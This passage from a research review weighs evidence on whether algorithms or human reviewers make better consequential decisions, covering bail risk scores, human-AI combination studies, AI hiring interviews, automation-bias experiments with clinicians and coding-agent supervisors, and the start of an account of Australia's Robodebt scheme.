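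This is some of the strongest evidence that removing the human could improve consequential decisions. But it comes from a simulation, and no court handed its decisions to the algorithm. The percentages are also at the upper end of Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates.

In 2024 the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Software did better than the judges if it took over only the decisions where they made such mistakes. If it took over every decision, whether it did better depended on how one weighs jailing people against preventing misconduct. The data therefore support automating some bail decisions more clearly than automating all of them.

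### Judges who override a risk score

Many American courts give judges a risk score and let them depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether those departures help, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted such a score early.

A judge who releases more people than the score recommends may just be more lenient, which reflects different values rather than poor prediction. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge frees 80% of defendants, the algorithm also frees 80%, starting with the lowest scores. Whichever predicts better will then have less misconduct among the people released.

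The selective-labels problem applies here too, because the algorithm would free some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues again relied on the roughly random assignment of cases. Among defendants with scores below a given cutoff, they looked at how the misconduct rate changed from judges who released few to judges who released many. They then extended that trend to estimate the rate if everyone below the cutoff were released, and repeated this for many cutoffs. Several ways of fitting the trend gave similar results.

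On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. In the earlier formula, a reviewer who overrides at random has *q* equal to *f*, and so reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

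The other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They used the recorded information much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence.

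A court might therefore do best by letting only its most skilled judges override the score. Picking them in advance would be hard, because they were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The sample was also small, at 62 judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's count. To use this finding, a court would have to measure its own judges' overrides over many cases, which few deployers do for any kind of reviewer.

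Angelova and colleagues cite older research with similar results in other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

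### A randomised trial of a risk score

A more direct approach is to show a judge the score in some cases and withhold it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either demands cash bail or releases the defendant without a deposit. The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors such as age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns it into a recommendation. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and a random draw determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

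Random assignment lets the researchers compare errors that they cannot count. An unnecessary demand for cash bail is one imposed on somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Within each half of the trial,

unnecessary cash bail = people who would have stayed out of trouble − people released without a deposit who did stay out of trouble

Nobody knows how many people would stay out of trouble if they were all released, but the number should be about the same in both halves of the cases, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one half from the other. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score the judge releases 620 people who then stay out of trouble, and in 1,000 cases with it, 600. The score has then led to 20 more unnecessary demands for cash bail.

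In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes. The judge rejected its recommendation in just over 30% of cases.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for its performance. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate was also higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees. The judge was the better choice if one unnecessary demand for cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. Below that weighting, the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting tested.

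Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when asked to decide from the same information. Today's models are far more capable, but given the same few facts about each person, they would still lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing.

These results appear to contradict the other two bail studies partly because the researchers tested different things. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as issued, with a threshold that led it to recommend cash bail more often than the judge did. A different threshold might have narrowed the gap. Deployers use both the ranking and the threshold, so both tests matter.

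The tools also differ. The PSA adds up points, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on a large set of past cases. A court therefore cannot learn much about the product it is considering from a finding that one algorithm beats a group of judges.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together.

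Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of performance. A positive value means the combination did better than what it was compared with.

| What the combination was compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
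| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Combining them worked best when people were better than the AI at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. When the same set-up was used for spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

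Combinations of people and AI also seemed to do well at creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, although the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. The difference between creation tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. This is a reason for a benefits office to treat drafting a letter with AI differently from approving an AI's decision on a claim.

The finding is hard to apply in practice because "the better of the two" is identified in hindsight, while a deployer has to guess beforehand whether the software or the official will do better. Most of the experiments also took place on researchers' own platforms, with participants ranging from doctors to paid online workers, so the averages may not hold for caseworkers.

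Most of those systems are now out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. This produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

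Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI, which a deployer needs to know when considering whether to remove them. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now on sale. If AI continues to improve faster than people do, more tasks will fall into the last row of the table.

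Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found a similar gain, but it was statistically uncertain and came from only three experiments. In nearly all the systems it covered, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the whole decision again. An office could instead use software to check dates and sums while an official judges whether a claimant's explanation is believable.

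### AI interviewers in hiring

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest recent field trial in hiring. The trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, others spoke to an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, and a third group could choose. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, the main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants whom the researchers assigned directly to one kind of interviewer.

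Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using a standardised test and an interview conducted by either a person or a machine. The trial therefore shows what happens when a machine collects information for a decision, but provides little evidence about letting a machine decide.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which gave the recruiters more relevant information.

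Part of the increase in offers could also be due to who conducted the interviews that recruiters scored. Recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews themselves but scored the AI's interviews as outsiders, and they may judge a conversation differently when they took part in it. This matters less for the later outcomes. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to remain after a month.

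When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, and reports of gender discrimination were lower with it, at 3.30% against 5.98%. This gives some support to Huq's doubt that human deciders show people more respect. But 5% of applicants with an AI interviewer ended the call because they would not talk to a machine, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Refusal can be much more common. *Better Together*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted recruitment, invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Applicants who give up at this stage are excluded without anyone having decided to reject them.

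The savings are also uncertain, because recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. PSG Global Solutions supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### What the comparisons leave out

All these studies judge decisions against recorded outcomes. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on where the police patrol. If an algorithm learns from arrests and is then tested on arrests, the same distortion affects both the prediction and the test. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use missed court dates, which the court records itself. This favours the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used missed court dates as its main measure.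 In hiring, the selective-labels problem remains, because Jabarian and Henkel could follow only the people who got jobs. They could not tell whether either kind of interview led recruiters to reject applicants who would have done well.

A recorded outcome may also be the wrong measure of a decision. Judges who pass sentence consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be pursuing one of those other aims. Researchers call this the omitted-payoff problem. Bail suits these comparisons because the law in the places studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Few other important decisions have such a narrow aim. In hiring, for example,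 a company that judges recruiters by whether new staff stay for a month will favour applicants with few alternatives, even if others would do the job better.

Sometimes people disagree about whether a machine's decisions are better only because they disagree about aims. In Virginia, a risk score recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a tentative simulation in which judges who always followed it would have imposed shorter sentences and jailed fewer people, but with slightly more reoffending. The legislature had introduced the score to keep low-risk people out of prison, so this result was an improvement by its standard, though a failure to anyone who cared only about reoffending.

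Most studies of risk tools examine which groups bear the errors by checking whether people with high scores go on to reoffend equally often in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found the tools broadly comparable across racial groups on this measure, though three of the studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. They warn that other measures might have produced different results.

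A tool can be right equally often about the people it flags in two groups, yet wrongly flag a larger share of those who would not reoffend in one group than in the other. In a made-up example, each group has 1,000 people, and 400 in the first and 200 in the second would reoffend. The tool flags 400 people in the first group, 240 of them correctly, and 200 in the second, 120 of them correctly. It is right about 60% of the people it flags in both groups, so it passes the usual check. But it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 27%, and only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%.

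Overall results can hide gaps between groups even when an audit uses the right measure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The groups fared equally overall, but differences appeared when the auditor looked separately at salary levels, ages and combinations of characteristics.

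Finally, a machine can make better decisions on average and still make poor decisions about individuals. For six pretrial risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite scores of 0.64 to 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy called AUC. AUC is the chance that, in a random pair of defendants, one who went on to misbehave and one who did not, the tool gave the first a higher risk. A tool in this range puts between 27% and 36% of such pairs in the wrong order. It may still be more accurate than a judge, because judges also find the task hard, but that is a low standard when the consequence is jail.

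Switching to software also changes who suffers the errors. Suppose an official would be wrong about 100 people in 1,000 and software would be wrong about 80, including 50 of the same people. The switch spares 50 people a wrong decision but imposes one on 30 others whom the official would have treated correctly. A study comparing the two would find 20 fewer errors with software, but each of those 30 people could fairly object that a person would have got their case right.

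## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistake only after noticing it. Researchers test how often reviewers notice mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong outputs and counting the corrections. In the notation used earlier, *q* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Most of these experiments measure *q* much better than *f*, so they show how many mistakes reviewers miss but often don't show whether review does more good than harm.

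### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

People pay less attention when a system is nearly always right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running a larger experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Relaxing is often sensible, because most checks of a reliable system find nothing, but it leaves people less alert to the errors that do occur. Reviewers also get little practice at recognising rare errors and have good reason to assume they have misunderstood when something looks odd, so they may become less effective as the system improves.

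Seeing a system's answer also changes how people examine a case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws on a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which distinguish two forms of automation bias. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, such as when a benefits officer pays a claim despite an obviously altered payslip because the software did not flag it. A commission error is following the system's advice when other evidence contradicts it, such as when the officer refuses a flagged claim even though a letter in the file explains the discrepancy. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system.

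A machine's answer can influence people even if they don't accept it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public, after seeing a risk score, gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations without realising it.

Finally, unused skills decay, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. A caseworker who has not worked out an entitlement by hand for three years will find it hard to spot a wrong one. One AI user in the interviews said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This is one person's account, and experiments lasting an hour or two can't measure a loss that takes years. Green adds that organisations usually buy a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, and that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

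### Clinicians shown wrong advice

Medicine allows fairly clean tests because researchers can settle the right answer in advance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience. The last column below combines these results at the experiment's error rate of 30%.

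| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. They also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct ones, so their overall error rate was barely below the 30% they would have had by accepting every suggestion. The other two groups had error rates above 30%. Radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring categories, so not every departure would have harmed a patient, but the figures show how easily *f* can cancel the benefit of *q*.

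*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors did better. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

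The averages understate the effect of the flawed advice because they include the three cases with sound advice. The doctors who received flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Training did not fully protect the doctors from the flawed advice, and whether it helped at all is unknown because every doctor in the trial had received it.

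Both experiments compare good advice with bad, so neither shows whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured decisions made without advice. Correct advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided. A person asked to check a displayed answer can therefore do worse than if they had decided alone. According to the review, people also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for benefit claims, where verification may mean telephoning a former employer.

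### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people pick job candidates using recommendations from a simulated language model. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers varied how strongly these recommendations favoured one race.

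HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral AI. Participants followed moderately biased recommendations, and when the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The article also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

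Because the candidates were equally qualified, a participant could defend each choice on its own. The discrimination appeared only in the totals, which someone reviewing one vacancy would not see. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that case-by-case review can fail to detect bias in a system, but it is a weak test of whether people notice a mistake in a file.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had members of the public add numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one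 left them out.

The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair model, the generic model or no model, and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Professionals without a model tended to favour women. Those with the fair model did not, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also turned choices against Italians.

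The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the recommendation, although the gain is probably inflated because the models were trained on the same applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, and that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. The professionals still passed on some of the generic model's bias.

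The difference between 90% and 55% may be due to the other information the reviewers had. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally good, so a recommendation could decide the choice between them. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their own priorities before seeing any recommendation. No single rate of deference applies to all kinds of casework.

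### People supervising coding agents

An agent hands over finished work, often after many steps that nobody watched. Programming is convenient for studying whether people catch an agent's errors because researchers can test whether the code is correct. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python to have an agent write six short functions. Two of the results were correct, two had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect that passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

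In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

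| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Few participants were idle, and the largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the participant misread a result on the screen that revealed the error. A benefits officer who rereads the software's summary of a claim is doing the same sort of check, which a log would record as a review.

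Reviewers' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defects, either. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place. The people who fixed defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who measures clicks or speed may reward the wrong reviewers. The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the effect of skill matches the pattern among radiologists.

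Alertness also faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them heavy users of agents, and found similar shortcuts at work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The developers wanted oversight to be efficient and accepted that it would be imperfect. They did much of it in advance, by restricting what the agent could do and planning the work with it. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large company as the researchers. Less expert users may well have more trouble overseeing agents.

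### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Laws and official guidance often assume that a human reviewer will catch the machine's errors. Green surveyed 41 documents, including statutes, bills, guidance and papers on two contested American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that there is no good evidence that it helps to ban solely automated decisions, require human discretion or require meaningful review. Adding a token human is enough to escape a ban. Most high-stakes settings already allow discretion, and people tend to make predictions worse when they use it. Meaningful review usually includes authority to override, which has the same weakness as discretion. It also usually includes explanations, which can increase trust in wrong answers, and instructions to consider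 everything, which do not remove automation bias.

The second part of the argument is that a human reviewer gives a tool legitimacy, which lets officials adopt it even if they would not trust it by itself. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when passing sentence. The court required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges to use discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than discretion if it does.

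The reply is persuasive against the court's reasoning in that case but less so against oversight in general, because a reviewer might let a score change some decisions and reject it in others where the file shows it to be wrong. Experiments have to test whether reviewers can tell these cases apart. Warnings, at least, look unpromising, since professionals in the European experiment followed the model that came with a warning as often as the model that did not.

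Reviewers also get blamed for machine errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics object.

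Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight, in two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely handle decisions that need little discretion. People would keep making decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm was untrustworthy. In mixed cases people would decide by default, and the algorithm would be used only if rigorous research showed a benefit. An agency that proposed human review would have to test it beforehand, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and track overrides afterwards.

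In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green bases this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, but small offices may be unable to run such experiments, and applicants wait while larger ones do. Keeping human decisions as the default isn't necessarily cautious, since many bail judges did badly compared with an algorithm. Green's verdict on reviewers is also too sweeping. The judge in the Dane County trial did better than the tool at avoiding unnecessary cash bail, and Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Those cases support Green's call to test reviewers before relying on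 them, but they don't justify assuming that the reviewers will fail.

Even if reviewers were excellent at catching errors, their review could not make an unjust use of software acceptable. By reducing the errors, it might make that use harder to oppose.

### Designs that improve review, and what they cost

Defenders of human review reply that it fails when organisations design it badly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide the work among people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for an effective overseer. Two are the authority and understanding that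 meaningful review already requires. The others are self-control, which fatigue can undermine, and the motivation to do the job properly. These requirements are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that any particular design meets them.

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the machine's. This directly counters anchoring, and Green cites experiments in which it improved the joint result. But a person then has to decide every case from scratch, which gives up most of the time the software saves. Nevada's referees would go back to spending about three hours on each unemployment appeal. Reviewers may also stick to a mistaken first answer, which would raise *f*. An agency could limit the extra work by having staff judge first in a random sample of cases.

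A deployer can plant known errors in the review queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. The closest evidence comes from the coding experiment, where participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, saw their results, and then fixed 51% in the next round. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions". However, everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Alertness also appeared to fade after a single correct task, which suggests that an agency would have to plant errors frequently.

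Planting known errors among the cases takes little of reviewers' time. If they handle 100,000 cases at five minutes each, one planted error for every 50 cases adds about 167 hours, or 2% of the workload. The results give the deployer an estimate of *q*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. Choosing realistic errors is harder, because the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The deployer must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant, and should include cases known to be correct so that it can tell if reviewers become too suspicious.

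**Selective referral.** Reviewers might do better if they checked only the doubtful cases. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded how participants experienced the task but did not establish that concentrating on these cases caught more errors.

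*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues: the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating with a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and traffic light were based on the average verdict of three models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped.

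Running three extra models costs little compared with a doctor's time. But the researchers had put the errors into one model's advice, so the other three had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, all four models might misread the same misleading record and show green. The coding experiment suggests that doctors would then trust the advice. One participant said of the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A deployer that refers only doubtful cases therefore still needs people to check a random sample of the rest, as DWP does.

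The evidence that reviewers catch more errors when given more time is indirect. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference was time spent on the repair, and the experiment did not assign people to work slowly or quickly. If reviewers did need five more minutes per case, 100,000 cases would take another 8,300 hours, doubling the total if each review already takes five minutes. For 10,000 referred cases, the extra time would be about 830 hours, so workload limits are much more practical when only selected cases are referred.

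*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's answers, whether right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice. For a benefits officer, a link to the payslip that the software read would be more useful than a paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious, provided the officer has time to open it.

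Permission to override the machine achieves little if reviewers do not feel free to use it. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and group sessions with 13 of the professionals who had taken part. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Providing both takes staff time and outcome data.

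Giving reviewers more authority can raise *f* as well as *q*, since a reviewer who can correct the machine can also act on a prejudice. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, as in Nevada's plan, so it may deter correct overrides as well as careless ones. The burden would be more even if reviewers also had to justify a random sample of their agreements.

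### How far the experiments resemble daily casework

Errors were far more common in these experiments than most deployers would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set, half of the cases in the trials with flawed medical advice, and two-thirds of the coding tasks. If people miss rare errors more often, a reviewer whose system is wrong 4% of the time will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did. Participants also spent only a few hours in the laboratory, so the experiments could not reproduce the boredom of doing the job for years.

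Other differences suggest that caseworkers may catch more errors than people in experiments do. One programmer said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so did not seem worth much effort, whereas a caseworker may know that a family will lose its rent money. Caseworkers can sometimes ask a colleague or call the claimant. They may also learn over time where a particular system goes wrong, but only if someone tells them how their decisions turned out.

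Observations from real settings are mixed as well. Besides the Allegheny staff who overrode many errors, Green describes police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more recent trial that looked for automation bias in working clinics. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot, PreA, with notes from consultations without it. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

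The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's material wholesale. But the result does not show that they would have caught an error, because the researchers planted none and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same notes.

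## Cases of systems that decided without checks

Experimenters know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors, but nobody has a list of errors for a system in daily use. A faulty system can run for years before a court or an inquiry works out what happened. The resulting records contain some of the most detailed evidence on automated decisions about real people, though some are stronger evidence than others. A royal commission makes findings after hearing witnesses, a regulator's decision may still be overturned on appeal, and a lawsuit that has not reached trial contains only allegations.

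### Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in social security benefits. The right payment depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which recipients had to report, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods. Software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government inferred that the person had under-reported and asked them to prove otherwise.

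An invented example shows how this creates a false debt. A student is employed by a café for the whole tax year but earns all of that year's A$26,000 from July to December. The student claims benefit only from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging turns the A$26,000 into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$100, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to A$5,200, although the student earned nothing in those fortnights and was entitled to the full benefit.

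The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both Deanna Amato and the government accepted, describes how one such debt arose. Amato's employer had reported paying her A$24,811 in the 2011–12 tax year. The department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05, then used that figure in place of the earnings she had reported for each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012. It concluded that it had overpaid her by A$2,924.28, more than the A$2,882.20 it had actually paid her for those months, and added a penalty of A$291.10.

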